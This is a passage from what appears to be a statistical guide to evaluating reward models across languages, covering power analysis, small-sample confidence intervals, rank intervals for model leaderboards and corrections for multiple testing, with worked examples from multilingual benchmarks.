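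The formula assumes independent items, equal weights and a reasonably large sample. When one of these fails, a team can estimate power by simulating the whole study many times. Card and colleagues set out a general procedure, which works as follows for two reward models:

1. Choose the significance test, the threshold (usually 0.05) and the number of pairs n.
2. Assume a true difference δ and a discordance rate ψ. These determine the probability that only A is correct, (ψ + δ)/2, and that only B is correct, (ψ − δ)/2.
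3. Draw n random outcomes with these probabilities.
4. Calculate the difference and its p-value, as if the outcomes were real results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. Power is the share of runs with a significant difference in the right direction.
6. If power is below 80%, increase n and start again.

In the worked example, a new model is 2 points better than an old one and the two agree on 90% of items. The new model alone is therefore correct on 6% of items and the old one alone on 4%. With 500 items, the simulated power is about 25%. With 2,000 items it is nearly 80%, which matches the formula. If the true difference were 4 points, 500 items would be enough.

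The same loop can handle more complicated tests. For a set such as PRIMEAPE, where ten pairs share each prompt, step 3 should draw whole prompts with all their pairs. For a weighted score, step 4 should apply the weights. The assumptions in step 2 have to come from a pilot or earlier work. Using a finished study's observed difference to calculate that study's own power adds no information, because the result only re-expresses the p-value.

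Card and colleagues used this approach to assess how researchers were using GLUE in 2020, when its tests served as the main yardstick for new language models. Three of the tests were too small for the improvements that researchers typically claimed:

| GLUE test | Items | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
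| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

They also examined 57 claims of a new best result from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about half of the differences would have been significant. M-RewardBench has more items per language than any of these three tests, but MM-Eval's safety and chat sets are smaller than WNLI.

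### Exaggerated and wrong-sign findings

A test with low power misses most real differences and overstates those it finds. For example, if two models truly differ by 3 points and ψ is 0.15, a test on 91 safety pairs reaches significance only when the measured difference is at least 8 points, so every significant result overstates the size of the true difference. By the normal approximation, this test has about 11% power, and the significant differences average about 10 points, more than three times the true value.

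In this example, about 3% of significant results favour the worse model. If the true difference were only 1 point, about a quarter would, and the average significant difference would be almost ten times too large. In Card and colleagues' example, significant results overstate the true 2-point difference by an average factor of 1.9 with 500 items and 1.1 with 2,000.

Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, observed both problems in real data. Lin tested ways of choosing which frames of a long video a model sees before it answers a question, first on 200 questions and then on the full set of 900. Three of four differences were larger on the 200 questions, up to 3.8 times as large, and the fourth changed sign. One method's advantage fell from 6.5 points on the 200 questions to 1.7 on the full set. Lin then drew 20,000 random sets of 200 from the 900 results, and in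 35.8% of them the apparent winner was the method that did worse on the full set.

With 200 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points. By the formula above, these minimum differences correspond to a ψ between 0.18 and 0.28, which is another sign that 0.15 can be optimistic.

If ten teams each test a new reward model on 90 pairs and publish only the significant improvements, most of the published differences will be exaggerated. A 12-point lead on a 90-pair Swahili safety set is some evidence that the leading model is better, but it is a poor estimate of how much better.

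### One model in two languages

The same formulas apply when comparing one reward model's accuracy in two languages, if the items are parallel. Each item then has a result in both languages, and ψ is the share of items that the model gets right in exactly one of them. A model that scores responses mostly by content will get the same items right in both languages, which keeps ψ low and makes the gap easier to measure.

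Gureja and colleagues measured this consistency with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the results are coded as right or wrong, with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the conversion is

ψ = (1 − κ) × [a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁)]

For a model that is 80% accurate in both languages, a κ of 0.5 gives a ψ of 0.16. Gureja and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was more consistent between English and other languages than Gemma 2 9B, although Gemma had higher average accuracy. Confirming a gap of a given size between English and Greek may therefore take fewer items for Llama. They also found that most disagreements with English were in chat, with fewer in safety and reasoning among the prompted judges. Chat also has the fewest pairs of the four sections, and both facts make it harder to measure whether a model does worse there than in English.

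When the items are not parallel, there is nothing to pair. The two accuracies come from separate samples, and their variances add:

standard error = √( a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂ )

At 80% accuracy, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 6,300 items in each language, or 2,900 if the items are parallel and ψ = 0.15. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,000 items in each language, or 470 under the same conditions.

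With 93 non-parallel pairs in each of two languages, the minimum detectable gap is about 16 points. Even with an unlimited number of pairs in English, the better-resourced language, a comparison with only 93 Swahili pairs could not reliably detect a gap of less than 12 points. A team with a limited budget for Swahili would do better to translate existing English pairs than to write unrelated ones, provided the translations are good enough to make the comparison fair.

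### Section weights and related items

An effective number of items expresses how much precision a benchmark loses by averaging section scores instead of counting every item equally. If section k has weight wₖ and nₖ items, and the variance per item is the same in each section, the weighted score is as precise as a simple average over

effective n = (Σ wₖ)² / Σ (wₖ² / nₖ)

items. For an equal average of the four M-RewardBench sections, this is 16 / (1/296 + 1/407 + 1/736 + 1/1,430), or about 2,030 items instead of 2,869. At ψ = 0.15, the minimum detectable difference rises from 2.0 to 2.4 points.

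The loss of precision is greater if models disagree most in the small sections. Suppose ψ is 0.30 in chat, 0.20 in chat-hard, 0.15 in safety and 0.10 in reasoning. With every pair counted equally, the detectable difference is still 2.0 points, but with equal section weights it is 3.0. A team that cares equally about the four skills should accept this loss, because the item-weighted average gives half the weight to reasoning. It should plan for extra pairs, though, and adding chat pairs gains the most precision per pair.

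In the English benchmark, Lambert and colleagues also give maths and code equal weight within reasoning, although there are 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs. Using the same rule for M-RewardBench would lower the effective number from about 2,030 to about 2,000.

The code pairs are also related, since they come from 164 programming problems, each in six programming languages, with a correct and a faulty solution. A model that misses a mistake in the Java version may well miss it in the Python version too. If the correlation were 0.28, the value implied by Miller's results on translated maths problems, the design effect would be 1 + 0.28 × 5 = 2.4, and the 984 code pairs would be equivalent to about 410 independent ones. All 2,869 pairs would then be equivalent to about 1,940, even with every item weighted equally. The real correlation for reward models on these problems may differ, but the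 item-level scores in English would be enough to estimate it.

The effect of such relationships varies greatly from test to test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied sets of 100 maths problems generated from templates, each of which produces many variants of the same question. The standard deviation of a model's score across sets was 2.7 points when each set used 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when each used ten templates with ten variants of each. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score in only 51% of the ten-template sets. The correlation between variants of a template was 0.74, compared with only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project.

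PRIMEAPE's 200 Yoruba pairs, ten per prompt, would provide as much information as about 150 independent pairs if the correlation between pairs from the same prompt were 0.04, but only about 26 if it were 0.74. Builders of new test sets for low-resource languages should therefore spend their budget on more prompts before adding answers to the same prompts.

Qiu also tested whether a small pilot can predict this loss before the main evaluation. Using results on 15 maths questions, Qiu predicted that moving from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. On other questions, it rose by a factor of 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. The simple design-effect formula gave only 2.77 because it doesn't account for the 100 templates being a large part of the available pool. For the programming tasks,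 results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one, and three were nearly as good. If a benchmark publishes item-level results for a few reward models, later users can therefore estimate how many independent items it is equivalent to.

### Running a prompted judge more than once

A trained scoring model gives the same score every time, so only more pairs can make its accuracy more precise. A prompted judge may change its verdict from one run to the next, and averaging several runs removes part of that noise. Miller extends the formula for the number of items to cover this case:

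n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each judge's result varies between runs on the same item. ω² measures how much the true difference between the judges varies from item to item, and adding runs does not reduce it. With one run each, the three terms add up to ψ − δ².

Running each judge twice on the pilot items is enough to estimate σ², which is half the share of items on which the two results differ. If ψ is 0.15 and each judge changes its verdict on 4% of items, σ² is 0.02 for each judge and ω² is about 0.11. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes about 2,900 pairs with one run, 2,300 with five runs and 2,200 with an unlimited number. Five runs would be worthwhile in a language where native speakers have to check every pair, but 200 pairs would still be too few.

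Repeated runs help more when the judge is erratic. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Two runs then reduce the variance of a model's score by a third and four runs by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Miller calculates that going from one run to ten on 198 questions lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8, because the stated assumptions give an ω² of 1/12, not 1/9.

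Repeated runs on the same pairs do not add items, so a team has to average the runs for each pair before calculating the standard error across pairs. Treating five runs on 200 pairs as 1,000 results would make the interval much too narrow. Results from the two orders in which a judge can see the answers have to be averaged in the same way. McNemar's test does not apply to these averages because they are no longer simply right or wrong, so the team has to use their paired standard error instead.

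If a judge replies with a single letter and no reasoning, its probability for the correct letter can serve as the score, which removes the random part without any repeats. Lowering the judge's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, is not a good substitute. At zero temperature the judge always gives its most likely verdict, so it is always right on an item where it had a 60% chance of being right, and always wrong where it had a 40% chance. In another of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and leaves the total variance the same as with one random run. Lowering the temperature can also change the judge's accuracy, so a team should test a judge at the temperature it plans to use.

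### Intervals for small test sets

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many independent items approximately follow a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested how well this works with few items. Random values were drawn for a model's true accuracy, and test results were simulated for 3, 10, 30 or 100 items to count how often each type of interval contained the true value. The normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much their average varies, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

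The simulated accuracies covered the whole range from 0 to 100%. The normal interval performs worst near the two ends, so the shortfall for a model at 75% would be smaller. But accuracy on safety tests is often near the upper end. If a model gets all 93 safety pairs right, the normal interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

For the accuracy of a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that had close to the right coverage at every size. One is the Wilson interval. For a measured accuracy a, n items and z = 1.96, it is

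[ a + z²/(2n) ± z √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After s correct and f wrong results, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution.

If a model gets 38 of MM-Eval's 40 Catalan chat pairs right, the normal interval for its accuracy runs from 88.2% to an impossible 101.8%. The Wilson interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6%, and the Bayesian one from 83.5% to 98.5%. For a perfect score of 93 out of 93, the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. Standard statistical software also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

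Comparing two models on a small set is harder. None of the non-Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried for paired results reached the right coverage with few items. Their preferred method draws thousands of combinations of two accuracies and a correlation between the models' results. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed two-by-two table. The interval contains the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy. The same draws give the probability that A is better than B, which developers often want to know. If only the two totals are available, drawing each accuracy from its own Beta distribution is a reasonable fallback, though the interval will usually be wider.

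Bayesian intervals depend on the starting assumption, which can matter with 40 items. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, while still assuming all accuracies were equally likely. The Bayesian intervals' coverage generally remained at least as good as the normal interval's. Bowyer and colleagues give no number of items above which the normal interval is safe, and point out that the alternatives work just as well on large sets, so there is little reason not to use them everywhere.

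Small sets with several pairs per prompt need more care because the Wilson interval assumes independent items. In simulations with grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave overly narrow intervals when there were few items. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage throughout. For PRIMEAPE's Yoruba pairs, this model would have one success rate for each of the 20 prompts.

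## Putting intervals on a ranking within one language

A reader of a ranking of ten reward models on Arabic is comparing 45 pairs at once. A rank interval shows how much of that order the data support. If a model's interval is 3–5, the test does not show whether it is third, fourth or fifth.

### Why overlapping score intervals are a poor guide

Two models can differ significantly even when the intervals around their scores overlap, although overlap is commonly treated as a tie. On M-RewardBench in Arabic, Llama 3 70B scores 70.8% and Command R+ scores 68.5%. With 2,869 pairs, their 95% intervals overlap, running from 69.1% to 72.5% and from 66.8% to 70.2%. But both models scored the same pairs, and if they disagree on 20% of them (ψ = 0.20), the standard error of the difference is 0.83 points and the 2.3-point gap is significant (p = 0.006). Someone who had planned only this comparison could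 conclude that Llama 3 70B is better in Arabic.

Two intervals of this width stop overlapping when the scores are about 3.4 points apart, about twice the 1.6 points required in the paired comparison. Checking for overlap can also be too lenient when many models are compared. If each model were scored on a separate sample of items, the intervals would stop overlapping at a gap of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. That gap is more than enough for one comparison, which requires 1.96, but too small for all 45 comparisons between ten models, which require about 3.2.

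A rank depends only on the differences between models, and separate score intervals do not show how precisely a test measures those differences. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore call ranks inferred from separate intervals generally invalid. Rank ranges inferred this way can contain the true rank more or less often than intended.

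### Why resampling the ranks fails

Another common method is the bootstrap, which for a ranking usually works as follows:

1. Draw 2,869 pairs at random from the 2,869 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every model's accuracy on this new set and rank the models.
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times.
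4. For each model, take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its ranks.

The OECD has used a procedure of this kind to publish a "range of ranks" for each country in PISA, its international school test, according to Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*.

The procedure works if all the models are far apart, but not if some are tied or nearly tied. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved this and identified the cause. Let g be the true gap between two models, measured in standard errors. Then

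gap in the original test = g + e₁

gap in a resample = g + e₁ + e₂

where e₁ is the random error of the original test and e₂ is the extra error from resampling. The first error is the same in every resample, so the resampled gaps centre on g + e₁ instead of g. If one model is truly better, g grows with the square root of the number of items, and e₁ soon stops mattering. If the models are equally accurate, g is zero for any number of items, and e₁ stays as large as e₂.

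An error of this kind would do little harm to an average, which changes smoothly with the data. But a rank changes by a whole place whenever two scores cross, so a small error can move a model several places when the models are nearly equal. Suppose ten equally accurate models score 91 pairs, and any two of them disagree on 20% of the pairs. The top and bottom scores will typically be about ten points apart by chance alone. The bootstrap resamples data that already contain this accidental spread, so the bottom model will rarely come first in a resample. Its interval will therefore usually exclude first place, even though the models are equally accurate.

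Neuhof and Benjamini measured the effect in simulations with 10 or 30 models whose true scores they set. Bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied. When some models had identical true scores, this fell to 66%, while intervals built from pairwise tests still achieved 98%. These figures are averages over intervals meant to have 90%, 95% or 98% coverage. More data hardly helped. For 95% intervals with ties and uncorrelated models, going from 10 to 200 observations per model raised the bootstrap's coverage from 71% to about 77% with 10 models, and left it at about 57% with 30.

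Near ties cause the same failure as exact ties. This matters because two reward models may never be exactly equal, and because Neuhof and Benjamini use a strict definition, under which an interval has to contain every place that the tied models share. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, simulated ten institutions whose true values all lay within a tenth of a standard error. A version of the bootstrap meant to cover all ten ranks at once in 95% of cases did so in 37%. Coverage was 54% when the values spread over one standard error, 84% over seven and 90% over fifteen. Reward models are often nearly tied. In Arabic, URM Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are 0.3 points apart, or about 0.4 standard errors at ψ = 0.20.

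Hall and Miller show that, when the true gaps are fixed, drawing m items per resample instead of n can repair the bootstrap, provided m is large but a small fraction of n. The user has to choose m, and the best value depends on constants that are hard to estimate. Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, replace the rank, which changes in jumps, with a smoothed version. Mogstad and colleagues point out that this method also requires settings to be chosen carefully.

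Hall and Miller found that in many cases the ordinary bootstrap correctly identifies which ranks are possible in large samples, even though it gets their probabilities wrong. A model that comes first in 80% of resamples therefore does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being the best.

### Counting the models shown to be better and worse

A valid method avoids resampling the ranks and tests the differences between models instead:

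1. Compare every pair of models with a paired test, such as McNemar's.
2. Set a stricter significance threshold, so that the probability of even one false finding among all the comparisons is at most 5%. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides 5% by the number of comparisons.
3. For each model, count how many models the tests show to be better (b) and how many they show to be worse (w).

If there are M models and rank 1 is the best, the rank interval is

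b + 1 to M − w

Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) prove in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* that the interval contains the true rank with at least 95% probability. If every finding is correct, at least b models are truly better and at least w are truly worse, so the true rank lies in the interval. The interval can miss the true rank only if at least one finding is false, and the correction limits that probability to 5%. Missing a real difference only widens the interval.

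The findings have to include a direction, because knowing only that two models differ isn't enough to rank them. The correction therefore also has to cover findings that favour the wrong model. Al Mohamad and colleagues rejected some well-known refinements of multiple testing because nobody had proved that they control this error.

Authors differ on whether to give tied models the best, worst or average of the places they share. Bazylik and colleagues show that the interval covers the rank with the same probability under any reasonable convention.

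Papers also number ranks in opposite directions. Mogstad and colleagues give rank 1 to the best. Neuhof and Benjamini's method gives rank 1 to the worst model and rank M to the best, although their table of chatbots gives rank 1 to the best. Reversing the direction swaps the roles of b and w, so anyone comparing results from one paper's formula with another paper's results should check the direction first.

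Guaranteeing the error rate makes the intervals somewhat wider. Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 45 language models from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For about half of the models, the interval was the same as the "rank spread" that Arena publishes, and for most of the others it was wider by a few places. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, had a published spread of 27 to 32 and a test-based interval of 25 to 35.

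### Ten models in Arabic

In the results of Gureja and colleagues, the ten models with the highest average scores have Arabic scores between 63.7% and 83.7%. Suppose that any two of the models disagree on 20% of the pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons, a gap has to exceed 3.26 standard errors to be significant:

3.26 × √(0.20 / 2,869) = 0.027, or 2.7 points

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lead Gemma 2 9B by more than 2.7 points, and Gemma leads five models by more than that. Gemma's rank interval therefore runs from 3 (2 + 1) to 5 (10 − 5). The table below shows the intervals for all ten models, and what they would be if a smaller test had produced the same scores.

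| Model | Arabic score | 2,869 pairs | 800 pairs | 200 pairs | 91 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.7 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–5 | 1–9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.2 | 2 | 1–5 | 1–8 | 1–9 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 1–9 | 1–10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.4 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 1–9 | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.8 | 3–5 | 2–6 | 1–9 | 1–10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.8 | 6–9 | 5–9 | 2–10 | 1–10 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.4 | 6–9 | 6–9 | 2–10 | 1–10 |
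| Aya Expanse 32B | 70.1 | 6–9 | 6–9 | 2–10 | 1–10 |
| Command R+ | 68.5 | 6–9 | 6–10 | 3–10 | 1–10 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 63.7 | 10 | 9–10 | 6–10 | 3–10 |
| Gap needed (points) | | 2.7 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 15.3 |
| Comparisons settled, of 45 | | 36 | 30 | 10 | 2 |

With 2,869 pairs, the test sorts the ten models into five levels. It identifies the best, second-best and worst models, and places the other seven in two groups between the second-best and the worst, but it can't determine the order within either group. With 91 pairs, about as many as each language has in MM-Eval's safety set, the only clear differences are that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are both better than Tülu 2 13B DPO.

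Estimated rankability is Al Mohamad and colleagues' term for the share of comparisons that a test settles. Here it is 80% with 2,869 pairs and 4% with 91. A low value can mean that the models are equally good or that the test is too small. When Al Mohamad and colleagues ranked 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths after abdominal aneurysm surgery, the intervals covered the whole range of ranks, and the data could not show whether the hospitals were equally good or the sample was too small.

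Ranking several models takes more pairs than comparing two. With 2,869 pairs and ψ = 0.20, a single planned comparison has 80% power to detect a difference of 2.3 points. In a full ranking of ten models, the difference has to be 3.4 points for the same power. If the measured Arabic scores were exactly right, putting all ten models in order would take about 370,000 pairs, because two of the gaps between adjacent models are only 0.3 points.

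The value of ψ is an assumption, but the five levels stay the same for any ψ from 0.15 to 0.33. If GPT-4o and URM Llama 3.1 8B made unrelated errors, ψ would be 0.34 for these two, and GPT-4o's lead of 3.5 points would be slightly too small to put them on different levels. Models usually find some of the same pairs difficult, so the real value is probably lower, but second place is less secure than the table suggests.

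Counting the four sections equally raises the required gap from 2.7 to 3.2 points. The ten models were selected from 24, and correcting for all 276 comparisons among those 24 would instead raise it to 3.1 points. Either change alone leaves the five levels intact, but together they raise the required gap to 3.7 points. GPT-4 Turbo would then rank 1–2 and GPT-4o 1–3.

Gureja and colleagues published these results in 2024, and developers have released many stronger models since. The example shows how reliably 2,869 pairs can rank models, but it shouldn't be used to choose a model for Arabic today.

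### A threshold based on the largest error

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores how the comparisons are related. If URM Llama 3.1 8B happens to do well on the sampled pairs, it gains on all nine other models at once. Mogstad and colleagues take this into account with a bootstrap of the largest error, known as the max-statistic bootstrap. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe a free package for the statistics program R that carries it out:

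1. Calculate each model's accuracy, and estimate from the item-level results how the errors in these accuracies vary and correlate. This gives a covariance matrix Σ.
2. Draw a set of random errors, Z₁ to Z_M, from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.
3. For every pair of models j and k, divide |Z_j − Z_k| by the standard error of the difference between them, and record the largest result.
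4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the critical value c.
5. Give each measured difference an interval of ± c standard errors. One model is shown to be better than another if the interval excludes zero.
6. Count the better and worse models as before.

This bootstrap avoids the problem that Hall and Miller found because it simulates the errors in the differences, which are close to normal in large samples, instead of resampling ranks. If none of the errors in the 45 differences exceeds c standard errors, each of the 45 intervals contains its true difference, so every rank interval contains the true rank.

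If all pairs of models have the same ψ, the critical value for ten models is 3.16, compared with 3.26 for Bonferroni. The gap needed in Arabic falls from 2.7 to 2.6 points, which changes none of the intervals. The gain is larger when some models are strongly correlated, as different versions of the same model may be. Chetverikov and colleagues also describe a stepwise version that recalculates c for the remaining comparisons after some are settled, which can settle a few more.

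Al Mohamad and colleagues use a similar critical value from Tukey's test, a method for comparing many averages. Their software, ICRanks, assumes that the scores have independent errors. This assumption suits comparisons of hospitals that treat different patients, but it usually makes the intervals wider than necessary for reward models that score the same pairs.

### One model, all models or the best

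Mogstad and colleagues distinguish three questions that need different intervals. The first is how one particular model ranks, which involves only its comparisons with the others. The second is how all the models rank at once, which requires an error rate that covers every comparison. The third is which models could be the best, or among the best few, and the answer is a list of models called a confidence set.

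With the max-statistic bootstrap, 2,869 pairs and ψ = 0.20, the answers for Arabic are as follows.

| Question | Comparisons covered | Gap needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Llama 3 70B rank? | 9 | 2.2 points | 6–8 |
| Where do all ten models rank? | 45 | 2.6 points | 1, 2, 3–5, 6–9, 10 |
| Which models could be the best? | 45 | 2.6 points | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Which models could be in the top three? | 45 | 2.6 points | the five highest-scoring models |

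Someone interested only in Llama 3 70B gets a narrower interval, because its 2.3-point lead over Command R+ is just large enough to separate the two. The interval is valid only if they chose the model before seeing the results. Neuhof and Benjamini, whose method produces intervals for one model at a time, warn that their guarantee is not enough when someone selects models after ranking them. A developer who picks the winner from the table needs the intervals for all models or the confidence set for the best model.

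csranks computes intervals that are valid for all models at once and lists the models that could be the best, which are those whose interval includes first place. For the top three, it lists the models whose interval includes third place or better. This list has at least a 95% probability of containing every true member of the top three, so it often has more than three names. Mogstad and colleagues also propose a more direct calculation that tends to give shorter lists, but csranks does not include it because it takes more computing time.

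A shortlist based only on scores can consist largely of lucky candidates. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined an experiment that helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods with high estimated mobility, meaning that children from poor families there later earned more. The organisers had chosen the top third of neighbourhoods by this estimate, but Mogstad and colleagues found no statistical evidence that they had higher mobility than the others. A team that shortlists the three highest-scoring models in a language with 91 pairs runs the same risk, because nine of the ten models could be the best according to the Bonferroni intervals.

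### Rank intervals for small test sets

The max-statistic bootstrap relies on a normal approximation, and Neuhof and Benjamini advise against csranks for small samples. Bazylik and colleagues tested this kind of bootstrap on simulated election surveys and found that some versions covered the true ranks less often than intended when there were few respondents. The intervals could also be needlessly wide. In a real survey of Greater Melbourne, the bootstrap placed the Green Party between third and seventh, while an exact method put it fourth.

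The exact method compares two parties using only the respondents who chose one or the other, much as McNemar's test compares two reward models using only the pairs on which they disagree. Exact McNemar p-values, corrected for the number of comparisons, therefore give valid rank intervals for any number of independent pairs. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops intervals with small-sample guarantees for a broader class of models.

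With 91 pairs and ψ = 0.20, two models disagree on about 18 pairs. For an exact test to reach significance after a Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons, one model has to be right on at least 17 of those 18, which means a lead of 17.6 points. In the Arabic results, only GPT-4 Turbo's 20-point lead over Tülu 2 13B DPO is that large.

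## Correcting for many languages and many models

A table of ten models in 22 languages allows 45 pairwise comparisons per language, or 990 in total. If all ten models were equally accurate and a reader tested every comparison at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would still look significant by chance.

Even with only two models, testing each language separately can produce false findings. If A and B are equally accurate in all 22 languages, tests at the 5% level will find a false difference in 1.1 languages on average. The probability of at least one false finding is 68% if the tests are independent. A finding that A beats B in Hebrew is therefore much weaker evidence if Hebrew was picked because it had the largest gap than if it was chosen before testing.

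Corrections for multiple testing limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

### Choosing the family of tests

Statisticians call the set of tests that share one error rate a family. A developer who plans a single comparison in Arabic has a family of one test, but if the developer looks at 22 languages and then reports the Arabic result because it stands out, the family has 22 tests.

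Choosing the family of comparisons after seeing the results defeats the purpose of correcting for them. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), a study of ways to adapt language models to more languages, corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems on each benchmark. Correcting only for a shortlist would have made the family's size depend on which systems did well. Correcting for all 28 pairs is stricter than correcting for a planned comparison of a few finalists with the original model.

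A study with several claims can group the tests for each claim into a separate family. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested how often four language models refuse requests in English and five Indic languages, under five cues. One family has 24 tests of whether the cues affect refusals, one for each model in each language. Another has 20 comparisons of an Indic language with English.

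In a multilingual table, correcting for the 45 comparisons within each language suits a reader who uses the models in one language. A claim about the whole table needs a correction for all 990 comparisons, because otherwise each of the 22 languages has its own 5% chance of a false finding.

### Four corrections applied to one list

Suppose a team compares models A and B in ten languages, and A leads in all of them. The second column below lists the p-values from smallest to largest, seven of which are under 0.05. The other columns show the threshold each correction sets for each p-value.

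| Position | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
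| 7 | 0.0450 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.2000 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.4000 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.7000 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| **Languages found** | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/m for every language, where m is the number of tests. Two p-values are small enough.

Holm's procedure controls the same family-wise error rate in steps. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it passes three languages and stops at the fourth, because 0.0120 is above 0.0071. The thresholds can rise because every language passed before the first false finding has a real difference, so any languages without one are still among those remaining. Holm's procedure never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni,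 and *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement between annotators, prefers it for that reason. Bonferroni is still useful for planning and for simple intervals.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It starts from the largest p-value and finds the last position k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/m. Every language up to that position counts as significant. The sixth p-value, 0.0290, is below its threshold of 0.0300, so six languages are significant. They include the fifth, although its p-value of 0.0270 is above its own threshold.

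The proof behind Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Comparing one pair of models on translated items usually comes close to meeting this condition, because a model that gains on an item in one language tends to gain in others. Comparing all pairs of ten models does not, because if B happens to do well on the sampled items, its deficit to A shrinks while its lead over C grows. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but for m tests it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for 990. When few differences are real, it can find fewer of them than Holm, as it does here.

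Holm suits a claim that names specific languages, such as "A is better in Swahili, Telugu and Basque", where the claim has to be right for every language named. Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, such as choosing languages for a larger test, where a few false positives do little harm. Its guarantee applies to the reported list as a whole, so the chance that any one language on the list is a false positive is not necessarily 5%.

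The choice of correction matters most when many differences are real but only moderately clear. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers from different chatbots resemble each other more than answers from different people do, using 30 prompts in each of 13 languages. Across 195 combinations of a language and a pair of model families, 163 intervals lay above zero without correction. Benjamini–Hochberg kept 161 of these findings and Holm kept 122. For repeated answers from a single model, the effect was about twice as large. Of 299 combinations, 281 showed the effect without correction and 271 did after Holm.

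### A measured case with nine models

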